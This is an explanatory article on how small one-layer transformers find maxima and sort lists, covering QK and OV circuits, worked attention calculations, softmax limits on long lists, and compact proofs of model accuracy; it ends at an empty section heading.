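# How small transformers sort, copy, reverse and search lists

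## The tasks, the models and how their weights are read

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single numbers) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sorting ten small integers takes far fewer. The sorting models that Qi and Zhong built at a four-day machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023 have about 15,000. At that size, a person can print the important products of weights as tables with ten or so rows and columns and work out the network's procedure from them. Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability.

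List tasks are good practice for interpretability research because every input has one right answer and the procedure a model learns can be compared with the standard ones programmers use. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, included several in a list of about 200 open problems for newcomers and others to try. In the table *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, he rated sorting lists of fixed length, sorting lists of variable length, taking the minimum or maximum of two integers, and permuting lists as suitable for beginners. Qi and Zhong took their project from that list. The day after their bootcamp ended, Alignment Jam (2023), a weekend hackathon with Nanda as its speaker, offered the same list as a source of ideas. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly entered a project on sorting, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. Only three people rated it, and they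 placed it third out of fifteen entries for mechanistic interpretability and thirteenth for its relevance to machine-learning safety.

Later that year, Callum McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) turned the exercise into a series of puzzles. Each month he published a small trained model and invited readers to explain it; the October model sorted lists. The puzzles were meant as training, but professional researchers have since followed up on them. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a division of labour between attention heads that McDougall had already noticed. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026) revived the format, and its April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), is to explain how two small models find the largest number in a list.

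### Five tasks and one format

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 9 2 6 | 9 |
| Sorting | 4 9 2 6 | 2 4 6 9 |
| Copying | 4 9 2 6 | 4 9 2 6 |
| Reversal | 4 9 2 6 | 6 2 9 4 |
| Successor | 6 | 7 |

The successor task differs a little from the others because its answer comes from a fixed order, such as the integers or the alphabet, and need not appear in the input. Sorting involves a step that looks similar, going from 6 to the next larger value in the list, here 9. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) also call this step a successor query in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, but it is a different operation, and "next-larger lookup" is a safer name.

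Tasks with a list as output usually use a single sequence made up of the input list, a separator token (SEP) and the output list. McDougall's *Mech Interp Challenge: October* (2023) gives the example 11, 2, 5, 0, 3, 9, SEP, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 11. The model should predict 0 at SEP, 2 at that 0, 3 at the 2, and so on until it predicts 11. When the model runs on its own, each prediction is added to the end of the sequence before the model makes the next one. During training the sequence already contains the correct output, so each position from SEP onward is a separate prediction problem.

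Gatmiry and colleagues write the sequence as $x_1,\ldots,x_K,\ \mathrm{SEP},\ x_{s(1)},\ldots,x_{s(K)}$, where $s$ puts the $K$ inputs in order. At the token $x_{s(i)}$, the model must predict $x_{s(i+1)}$, and the gap at that position is the difference between the two. In McDougall's example the gaps are 2, 1, 2, 4 and 2.

Small choices in the set-up change what a model has to learn. Gatmiry and colleagues sample the numbers to be sorted without replacement, so no value occurs twice. Qi and Zhong trained one model on lists with duplicates and another on lists of ten distinct values chosen from fifteen. Only 3,003 sorted lists are possible in the second case. The model's training probably included all of them, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it has learned to sort. Scores also depend on whether they count single output tokens (token accuracy) or whole outputs (sequence accuracy).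 If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right gets only about 85% of sixteen-token lists entirely right.

### From tokens to logits

The simplest model that can do any of these tasks has one attention layer and nothing else between input and output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algebra for this model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and most of the later projects use their notation.

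First, an embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token at each position $i$ into a vector $x_i$, which has 56 entries in Qi and Zhong's models.

Next, an attention head computes how much each position should read from each other position. Three learned matrices produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The score of position $j$ for a reader at position $i$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

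$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $m$ runs over all positions that $i$ may read. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so a position whose score is 2 higher than another's gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, writes the whole operation as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, with one row per position. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps with training. If the entries of queries and keys have variance near one, their dot product has variance near $d_k$ (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Without the division, scores that large would put nearly all weight on one position before the model had learned which position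 should get it.

The head then takes the weighted average of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. A further matrix $W_O$ converts the average back to the length of $x_i$, and the model adds the two. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the sum into one logit per vocabulary token:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\,(x_i + W_O\, r_i)$$

The model predicts the token with the highest logit. A layer with several heads runs them in parallel and adds all their outputs to $x_i$.

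### The QK and OV circuits

None of these matrices means much on its own, because the entries of the vectors carry no labels. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices together until both ends of the product are tokens. Substituting the embeddings into the score gives the QK circuit, and following an attended token through to the logits gives the OV circuit:

$$\text{QK} = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

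Each is a square table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The QK entry for row $a$, column $b$ is the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$) that query token $a$ gives to key token $b$. The OV entry for row $c$, column $b$ is how much attending to $b$ raises or lowers the logit of $c$. A third table, the direct path $W_U W_E$, gives the current token's effect on the prediction without attention. Ignoring minor terms, these three tables are the entire model if it has one layer and no positional information. With a vocabulary of ten digits, each table has a hundred entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that for a language model with 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion.

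The two circuits can be read separately because, if we record the model's attention weights and hold them fixed in a second run, the logits become a linear function of the tokens that the OV circuit describes completely. For a given attention weight, an attended token has the same effect on the logits whichever token attends to it, so a single head cannot treat an attended 7 as "output 7" for one token and "output 8" for another.

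With a vocabulary of three numbers, we can do the arithmetic by hand. Our example is a sorting model with the invented QK scores below, already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Its OV circuit has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each token raises only its own logit. We also assume that the direct path contributes nothing and that SEP's score is low enough to ignore.

| Query token | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
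|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input list is 3 1 2 and the model has produced its first output, so the sequence is 3 1 2 SEP 1. The query token is the final 1, so the first row applies. The exponentials are $e^2 = 7.39$ for the 3, $e^4 = 54.60$ for the 2, and $e^0 = 1$ for each of the two 1s, which makes 63.99 in total. Dividing each exponential by this total gives a weight of 0.853 for the 2, 0.115 for the 3, and 0.031 for the two 1s together. Multiplying these weights by 10 gives logits of 8.5 for 2, 1.2 for 3, and 0.3 for 1, so the model correctly predicts 2. The 2 then becomes the query token, and the second row puts 93% of the weight on the 3.

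If the input list had been 3 1, the first row would have given the 3 a weight of 0.79, and the model would have gone straight to the 3. The table's entries are not specific to any one list.

Entries in a QK table can be compared only within a row, because adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the attention weights. Qi and Zhong therefore shift each row so that its largest entry is 0. In an OV table, it helps to look at the diagonal first, because large positive entries there mean that attending to a token raises that token's own logit, which is copying. Elhage and colleagues summarise the same property with eigenvalues, which are mostly positive for a copying matrix. They warn that this is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

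### Direction, position and depth

With causal attention, a position can read only itself and earlier positions. The model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. With bidirectional attention, every position can read every other. This permits a different format, which Qi and Zhong also tried, where the model writes the sorted list at the input positions instead of after the input. It writes the smallest element at the first position, the next smallest at the second, and so on, all at once.

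Nothing in the formulas so far depends on where a token stands. Shuffle the input list, and a one-layer model makes exactly the same prediction. For sorting or finding a maximum that is harmless, but copying and reversing are impossible for such a model, because the order of the list is the answer. Most transformers therefore have a positional encoding, in the simplest version a vector $p_i$ for each position that the model adds to the token's embedding. The score then has four parts (leaving out the division):

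$$(x_a + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_b + p_j) = x_a^\top W_{QK}\, x_b + x_a^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_b + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. If the first part dominates, the head chooses what to read by content; if the last does, it chooses by position. Gatmiry and colleagues leave positional encodings out of their sorting models altogether. They argue that a model that encodes absolute position cannot extend to lists longer than those in training, and in preliminary runs they found that the encodings led to procedures that were harder to interpret.

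A second attention layer reads vectors that already contain information the first layer gathered, so its scores depend on more than the two tokens being compared, and a token-by-token QK table no longer describes it fully. Many models also have an MLP after each attention layer, a small non-linear network that works on each position separately and so cannot move information between positions. MLPs are much harder to read. Partly for that reason, Elhage and colleagues left them out of their framework, and they called the omission a major weakness. They also left out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vectors that McDougall's sorting model includes.

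### Testing a claimed mechanism

A clear pattern in a table suggests a procedure the model may follow. Even high accuracy does not show that the model relies on that pattern, because quite different procedures can give the same outputs on ordinary lists.

One check is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and measuring the accuracy again. Gatmiry and colleagues delete the second attention layer of their two-layer models and call the remaining sequence accuracy the model's "removability". A drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the component, but not what the component computes. The absence of a drop can also mislead if another head does the same job.

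Forcing attention is a more specific test. The researcher overrides the softmax, puts all of a head's weight on a chosen token and checks the model's prediction. In the three-number example, forcing the weight onto the 3 gives logits of 0, 0 and 10, so the prediction must change from 2 to 3. If it did not, the account of the OV circuit would be wrong. Gatmiry and colleagues report the "hijack success rate", the share of these interventions that switch the prediction to the chosen token. In a two-layer model, they can also restrict the change to one route, for instance by letting the first layer's forced attention reach the output but not the second layer. Qi and Zhong used a related method, keeping the query vector the same whatever the current token was, to test whether a model needs information about the token it has just written. These interventions can put a network into states that never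 arise in normal use, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

The most demanding test of a claimed mechanism is to use it to predict which inputs the model should get wrong, and then try them. Random lists are a poor substitute. One of Qi and Zhong's models made no mistakes in its first tests, and they found two lists it got wrong only after trying another million, weighted towards hard cases. McDougall asked entrants to supply such adversarial examples and explain why they work.

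The invented sorting model has a weakness that one can read straight off its table. For query token 1, the score of the 2 is ahead of the score of the 3 by only 2 points, so each copy of the 3 gets $1/7.4$ of the weight of the 2. Seven copies of the 3 are not enough to outweigh it, but eight are: with the list 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 2 1, the logits after the first output are 5.1 for 3 and 4.7 for 2, and the model leaves out the 2. Gatmiry and colleagues give the general condition in their discussion of finding a minimum. If the right token has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of a competitor has score $a_2$, the right token gets more attention only when

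$$a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

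## Finding the largest element with one attention head

A transformer can find the largest number in a list with only one step of attention, by putting most of its attention on that number and copying it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small models on this task, each from a different random seed, and measured how closely the models' weights fit that description. They then tried to use the description to prove mathematically that the models work.

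The Max-of-K task is to find the largest element in a list of length K. In the main experiments K is 4 and the elements are integers from 0 to 63, which allows $64^4$ or about 16.8 million lists. Each model has one attention head, no MLP, and vectors with 32 entries. There is no separator token. The model gives its answer at the last element of the list, so that element is the query token.

Each model saw 384,000 random lists in training, less than 2.5% of all possible lists. Gross and colleagues ran every model on every possible list and found a mean accuracy of 0.9992. Nearly all of these lists were new to the models, so memorisation cannot explain the score, though it might for Qi and Zhong's model, which has only 3,003 possible outputs. The average model still gets about 13,000 lists wrong.

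### The mechanism in the weights

The QK circuit is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, and its rows are nearly identical. In other words, the attention that a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last in the list. Within a row, the score rises steadily with the key token. After the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, each extra unit of key value adds 1.236 to the score on average, so for any query token $a$ and key token $b$:

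$$s(a,b) \approx c + 1.236\, b$$

The constant $c$ has no effect on the attention weights. Since $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$, a 63 receives 3.44 times as much attention as a 62, about 12 times as much as a 61, and about 41 times as much as a 60.

Gross and colleagues checked this reading with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simpler tables, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and gives each one a size. In the QK table, the largest component has a size of about 7,800 and the next about 13. The largest component's column, which corresponds to the query token, is almost constant, while its row increases with the number the key token represents. The other components add very little, although a plot of one model shows faint bands, which means that the preference for large numbers is slightly stronger for some query tokens than for others.

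The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to. Its diagonal entries are about 21.7 higher than the average off-diagonal entry, so attending to a number raises that number's logit far more than it raises the others on average. Because the model passes 64 different tokens through vectors with 32 entries, the off-diagonal entries cannot all be equal when the diagonal is large. Attending to a 63 therefore changes the other logits by varying amounts.

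The models also have positional encodings, although the task doesn't need them. Position changes the scores by only about 0.31 on average. When Gross and colleagues removed this contribution from the scores, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The direct path is also small, with entries of about 2.5, and mostly gives larger outputs a slight advantage.

### A worked list

In the list 60, 62, 62, 63, each 62 has a weight of $1/3.44 = 0.29$ relative to the 63, and the 60 has a weight of $1/40.8 = 0.02$. The total is $1 + 0.29 + 0.29 + 0.02 \approx 1.61$, so the 63 gets $1/1.61$ or about 0.62 of the attention. If we treat the OV circuit as adding 21.7 to the logit of a fully attended token and nothing to the others, the logit of 63 is about 13.5 and that of 62 is 7.9, so the model correctly predicts 63 by a comfortable margin.

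The margin shrinks as we add copies of 62:

| List | Attention on 63 | Attention on all 62s | Logit of 63 | Logit of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 62, 62, 63 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 13.5 | 7.9 |
| 62, 62, 62, 63 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 11.6 | 10.1 |
| 62, 62, 62, 62, 63 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

When a list contains one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets just over half of the attention. A fourth 62 would push that share below half and change the predicted answer to 62, but this can't happen in these models because their lists have only four numbers.

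All these figures are approximate because they use the average slope of the QK table and the average height of the OV diagonal, and leave out the minor terms. In the second row the lead is only 1.5, which the uneven off-diagonal entries of a particular model could easily reverse. The crossing point between three and four copies is more secure, because the slope varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.056, and two standard deviations either way give a factor between 3.1 and 3.9.

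There is little evidence that training stopped as soon as the slope was steep enough for lists of four. Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists consist of a maximum and three copies of the number just below it, and a model would see about six of them in training.

### The smallest numbers

The OV circuit does not copy every token reliably. In an average model, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for numbers above about 6.6. Attending to a 3, for instance, may raise another number's logit more than the logit for 3.

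This rarely matters, because the 3 gets almost no attention if the list contains any larger number. The weakness shows only when all four numbers are 6 or lower, as in $7^4 = 2{,}401$ lists, or about one in 7,000. Such lists are equally rare in training. A run of 384,000 random lists should include about 55 of them, and most runs would not include the list 0, 0, 0, 0. The models probably copy poorly in these cases because they had almost no examples to learn from.

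Based on these averages, the small numbers account for only a minority of the 13,000 mistakes. Many of the rest plausibly come from lists where another number is close to the maximum, but Gross and colleagues do not give a breakdown.

### The margin a maximum needs

The worked list is an instance of the condition $a_1 - a_2 > \log n$ from the end of the last section, where $a_1$ is the score of the maximum and $a_2$ is the score of each of $n$ copies of a rival. The condition holds when the maximum's weight, proportional to $e^{a_1}$, exceeds the rival's total weight, proportional to $n e^{a_2}$. If the OV circuit copies every number equally well, the model predicts whichever of the two has more total weight. In the Max-of-K models, the difference in scores is 1.236 times the difference in value. A rival one below the maximum therefore outweighs it from 4 copies onwards, a rival two below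 from 12, and a rival three below from 41.

Repeated values just below the maximum weaken this mechanism, but length alone does not. If all the numbers in a list are different, the ratios of the other numbers' attention weights to the maximum's are at most 0.29, 0.29², 0.29³ and so on. These ratios add up to no more than 0.41, so the maximum would keep at least 71% of the attention even in a list of all 64 numbers. Repeats of the maximum help, because $k$ copies of it reduce the required margin to $\log(n/k)$.

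### Why attention spreads as lists grow

A steeper slope would let the maximum outweigh more copies, but no fixed slope is enough for every length. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for any softmax head whose scores stay within fixed limits. Let the lowest possible score be $m$, the highest $M$, and the spread $\delta = M - m$. In a list of $n$ items, the numerator of the softmax is at most $e^M$ and the denominator, a sum of $n$ terms, is at least $n e^m$. The weight of any single item is therefore at most

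$$\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

The same reasoning gives a lower limit of $e^{-\delta}/n$. As $n$ grows, every item's weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, including that of the item the head is supposed to pick out.

In a one-layer model with a fixed vocabulary and no positional information, the lowest and highest possible attention scores are the lowest and highest entries of the QK table. In deeper models, attention outputs weighted averages of bounded vectors, and the MLPs are continuous, so they keep bounded inputs bounded. The scores in later layers are therefore bounded too, whatever the length of the list.

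How soon the problem appears depends on the list. Across the whole Max-of-K vocabulary, the spread is about $63 \times 1.236 \approx 78$, and $e^{78}$ is so large that the general limit doesn't constrain lists of realistic length. In a list of one 63 and many 62s, however, the spread is only 1.236. With ninety-nine 62s, the 63 gets about 3.4% of the attention. Veličković and colleagues use a list of this form, with one large value and a growing number of copies of a smaller one, to prove that a one-head model must eventually make mistakes. At some length, the output is identical, at the computer's precision, to that of a list without the large value.

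Spreads can also be small in real language models. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average spread of 5.69 across its attention heads. By the formula above, a head with that spread reading all 4,000 tokens can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention.

To see the effect on accuracy, they trained a single attention head, with MLPs before and after it, on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the model must give the label of the item with the highest priority. They then tested the model on much larger sets. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over ten seeds, and the results of a remedy they call adaptive temperature.

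| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing among ten labels would give 10%, so at 16,384 items the model does little better than chance. Plots show the attention weights spreading out as the sets grow, but this is probably not the only cause of the low accuracy. The priorities are continuous, and larger sets pack more of them into the same interval. The average difference between the top two is about $1/17$ with 16 items and $1/16{,}000$ with 16,384. The head must therefore pick out the largest item from many more items and by a much smaller margin. In some sets it gives the wrong item the highest score, and sharper attention would make those errors worse.

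This is why Veličković and colleagues do not simply switch to hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. The temperature $\theta$ is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. Lower values make the attention sharper, and zero would make it hard. They choose $\theta$ for each set from the entropy $H$ of the attention weights, which is zero when one item has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads:

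$$\theta = \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

The temperature stays at 1 when $H$ is 0.5 or less, and it never goes above 1. The data for fitting the formula came from sets in which the largest item did not have the highest score. For each of these sets, a search found the temperature that gave the largest item the most attention. The other sets had to be excluded because their best temperature is always zero.

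The remedy requires no retraining. Its gains at larger sizes are statistically significant but small, with a maximum of 3.9 percentage points at 1,024 items. Applying the same formula to a trained Gemma 2B did not work well on a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms, where a single number often takes up several tokens. Fine-tuning the model with adaptive temperature in place improved its results on nearly all thirty. Veličković and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

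They also mention earlier work that multiplies the scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of items. This meets the margin condition, because a margin of 1.236 becomes $1.236 \log n$, which is always greater than $\log n$. Copies of an item one below the maximum could then never outweigh the maximum, however many there were. But the scores no longer have a fixed limit, so the theorem no longer applies. They object that such a rule does not depend on how sharp the attention already is. Other methods replace softmax with functions that can give an item exactly zero weight.

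### Turning the explanation into a proof

The claims so far about the Max-of-K models rest on averages and plots. Gross and colleagues wanted a stricter test. A correct explanation of a model should let us prove that the model is accurate without running it on every input.

Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights of any model of this type never gives a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is the record of that calculation for one model, and its result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, or bound, for that model. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

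| Proof | What the calculation goes through | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | every list | 0.9992 | about $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | combinations of maximum, last element and one other number | 0.9531 | about $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | combinations of maximum and last element, with a worst case for the rest | 0.702 | about $2^{21}$ |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers, so it gives an exact bound without requiring any understanding of how the model works.

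The cubic proof, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the division into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. Because a head's output is a weighted average, the hardest lists have few distinct numbers. Take the list 61, 60, 63, 62. Either 61 or 60 does more to push a given wrong answer ahead of 63. Replacing the less harmful number with a second copy of the more harmful one can only make the list harder. If the model gets all such simplified lists right, it also gets the original right. The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last element and one other. Gross and colleagues also assume the least favourable order for each list, so they don't have to check every arrangement.

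These shortcuts reduce the work by a factor of about four million and lower the bound from 0.9992 to 0.9531. The models' accuracy doesn't change. The bound falls mostly because of lists that the model gets right but the proof cannot certify, for example because a simplified list fails where the original would not.

Even $64^3$ combinations are too many for the sub-cubic proof, so Gross and colleagues use the main finding about the QK circuit, that attention depends on the key token and rises with its value. For each maximum, they choose a minimum distance and group all numbers at least that far below it. They assume that every number in the group gets as much attention as the one that gets the most, and does as much harm through the OV circuit as the most harmful one. They count a list as wrong if it contains any number below the maximum by less than this distance.

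Assuming the worst separately for each part of the model weakens the lower bound, because the worst cases may contradict each other. For example, if we bound $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ by minimising each term separately, we may use one value of $y$ for $f$ and a different one for $g$, a combination that cannot occur. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$ and hardly on $z$, we can average it over $z$, move the average into the first term, and minimise only the small remainder separately. Doing this for the parts of the model that vary little with one of their inputs raises the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

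The savings matter more for longer lists. Gross and colleagues also trained models for K = 5, 10 and 20. All three groups are about 99.5% accurate or better on lists of the length they were trained on, so a single head can learn to find the largest of twenty numbers if it trains on lists that long. A brute-force proof for K = 20 would take about $2^{148}$ operations, too many for any computer. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4% on average.

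### What the proofs leave unexplained

Testing a model on a few thousand random lists would give a much closer figure for its accuracy than 0.702. The proofs are more useful for measuring how completely the explanation describes the model. "Attend to larger numbers and copy them" makes the calculation much shorter, but it leaves out many small irregularities in the weights, and anyone using it in a proof has to assume that these do as much harm as possible.

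Gross and colleagues found that the effects of those assumptions accumulate quickly. The QK table is the product of four matrices. After they removed the regular part of each, the entries of the remaining table differed by at most about 2 within a row. Increasing the key value by one adds about 7 to the attention score before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so irregularities of this size are harmless. But establishing this required multiplying the four matrices together, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. When they instead bounded each matrix separately and multiplied the bounds, the limit on the differences was about 47. That limit is too loose to rule out noise making the head attend more to a 57 than to a 63.

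In the real model, the errors in the four matrices mostly fail to reinforce each other. Nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there isn't one. This weakens the shortest proofs most. One that handles the direct path with this kind of approximation guarantees an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues also found no way to avoid multiplying out the OV circuit. We can see from the finished table that the circuit copies, but we don't fully understand how its matrices copy 64 tokens through 32 dimensions.

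Differences between the 151 models support this reading. When a proof keeps only the largest component of the QK table, the bound tends to be tighter for models in which that component is more dominant. A proof of the same length therefore guarantees more when the explanation fits the model better. The correlation is moderate, and dominance accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

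### Later work on compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock face. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This is stronger evidence than the Max-of-K correlation because it compares explanations of differing detail while holding proof length constant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade causal explanations of a model, whatever method produced them. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

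Researchers have so far had to devise the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how one might build them automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activity in several layers at once as a combination of a few features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and bounds the error at each step. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because a non-linear neuron's response to two features together is not the sum of its responses to each. In a small language model that writes stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total across features on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything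 about the full model because, as with Max-of-K, small errors grow when a proof has to assume the worst case at every step.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a different guarantee. It seeks to prove that the output of a circuit, the part of a network thought to perform a task, stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output. The proof must cover every input in a continuous region around chosen examples, which testing cannot do because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Such a proof shows that the circuit is faithful to the network in that region, but the network itself may still give wrong answers there.

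## Sorting distinct numbers by looking up the next larger one

A model that finds a maximum can use nearly the same attention scores for every query token, because its target is always the largest number in the list. In sorting, the target changes with every output. After writing a 3, for example, the model must find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 3.

In 2023, three separate projects trained one-layer transformers to sort lists without duplicates: Bagiński and Kolly's hackathon entry, one of Qi and Zhong's bootcamp experiments, and McDougall's October puzzle. All three found the same procedure, the next-larger lookup. The head attends from the value just written to the smallest larger value in the list, and the OV circuit copies that value to the output. The copy then becomes the next query token. If $t$ is the current token and $L$ is the input list, the next output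 is

$$\min\{k \in L : k > t\}$$

### The lookup step by step

To carry out this lookup, a head needs a QK table in which the row for $t$ has two properties. Among the values above $t$, those closer to $t$ must score higher. The value $t$ itself and everything below it must score lower than any value the model may need next. A simple table of this kind, with invented numbers that are already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is:

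$$s(t,k) = \begin{cases} -(k-t) & \text{if } k > t \\ -10 & \text{if } k \le t \end{cases}$$

For SEP, which comes before any output, we use the score $-k$, so the smallest number in the list scores highest. We also assume that no token attends to SEP. With the input list 7 5 12 3, the model then goes through these steps:

| Sequence so far | Current token | Larger values in the list | Attention on the smallest of them | Output |
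|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 5 12 3 SEP | SEP | 3, 5, 7, 12 | 87% | 3 |
| 7 5 12 3 SEP 3 | 3 | 5, 7, 12 | 88% | 5 |
| 7 5 12 3 SEP 3 5 | 5 | 7, 12 | 99% | 7 |
| 7 5 12 3 SEP 3 5 7 | 7 | 12 | 96% | 12 |

The list is complete after the 12. Neither Qi and Zhong nor McDougall trained their models to predict anything at that position, so the models' output there is meaningless.

In the third row, the head can read the 3 and the 5 that the model has already written as well as the four input numbers, but this doesn't affect the result. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* explains that the output so far contains only values up to and including the current one, which the lookup excludes anyway. The smallest value above the current one in the whole sequence is therefore always the smallest such value in the input. The head doesn't have to distinguish input from output, and the model doesn't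 have to record which numbers it has used, because they are always the input numbers up to and including the current one.

The same exclusion prevents the model from correcting mistakes. If the model skips 5 by going from 3 to 7, the 5 is below the current token, so the lookup will never return to it. The exclusion also prevents this method from handling repeated values, since the correct successor of one 5 may be another 5. Qi and Zhong's models for lists with repeated values work differently.

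### Evidence from three projects

Bagiński and Kolly trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer to sort lists of fixed length. They describe the learned operation as a search through the unsorted list for tokens greater than the current one, with more weight on those closer to it in the ordering. They also varied the number of heads, list length, vocabulary size and model complexity. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and models with more heads developed more complicated procedures.

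They also tried the task with zero-layer models. Such a model has no attention, only the direct path, so it makes the same prediction after a 5 whatever the list contains. If the lists are random, its best guess is always the current value plus one. For lists of $K$ distinct numbers from a vocabulary of $N$, that guess is right with probability $K/N$. This gives a baseline of two thirds for Qi and Zhong's lists, which contain ten of fifteen possible values, and about one fifth for McDougall's, which contain ten of 51.

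Qi and Zhong give the most detail about the weights. Their model has one head, no MLP and no layer normalization, and it sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14. After about 5,000 training batches of 1,024 lists each, the average loss was 0.0006, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.94% on the correct token. They then tested the model on all 3,003 possible sets, though not in every order, and it made no errors.

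By then the model had trained on each of those sets about 1,700 times on average, so the weights are better evidence than the score. Qi and Zhong found that the QK table is roughly upper-triangular. The high attention scores lie to the right of the diagonal, where the key is larger than the query, and within each row they generally fall as the key grows. The OV table has its largest entries on the diagonal, so it copies the attended token. For the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, 9, the attention weights follow the pattern expected from the tables.

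This model has positional encodings, which could have allowed a different procedure, but Qi and Zhong found that the position of a key token has very little effect on the scores. When the query token is later in the output, the scores shift slightly towards larger values. This makes sense because the ninth number in a sorted list is usually larger than the second, but the shift is too small to change the triangular pattern.

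Qi and Zhong describe the procedure as filtering the numbers, then choosing the smallest one left. A single row of the QK table does both. Their conclusion that the model implements this algorithm exactly is a little too strong, because the filter fails for the largest gaps between neighbouring numbers.

McDougall's model is larger, has two heads and sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. In his published solution, each number in the output again attends to the smallest number larger than itself and copies it, while SEP attends to the smallest number in the list. One head handles roughly the values from 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

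The model can sort without its second head. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals trained a one-head version for *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, and it reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. Its QK table has bands of high scores just above the diagonal and low scores just below it, and its OV table has a clear positive diagonal.

These projects agree, which is good evidence that the lookup doesn't depend on one vocabulary or one training run. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because all of these models have a single attention layer and no MLP, which leaves few ways to sort. Such models can still sort in other ways, as Qi and Zhong's models for repeated values show. The evidence is also mostly descriptive. For the model with distinct numbers, Qi and Zhong read the tables and checked an attention pattern, but did not test their reading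 by forcing attention.

### When the head attends to the wrong neighbour

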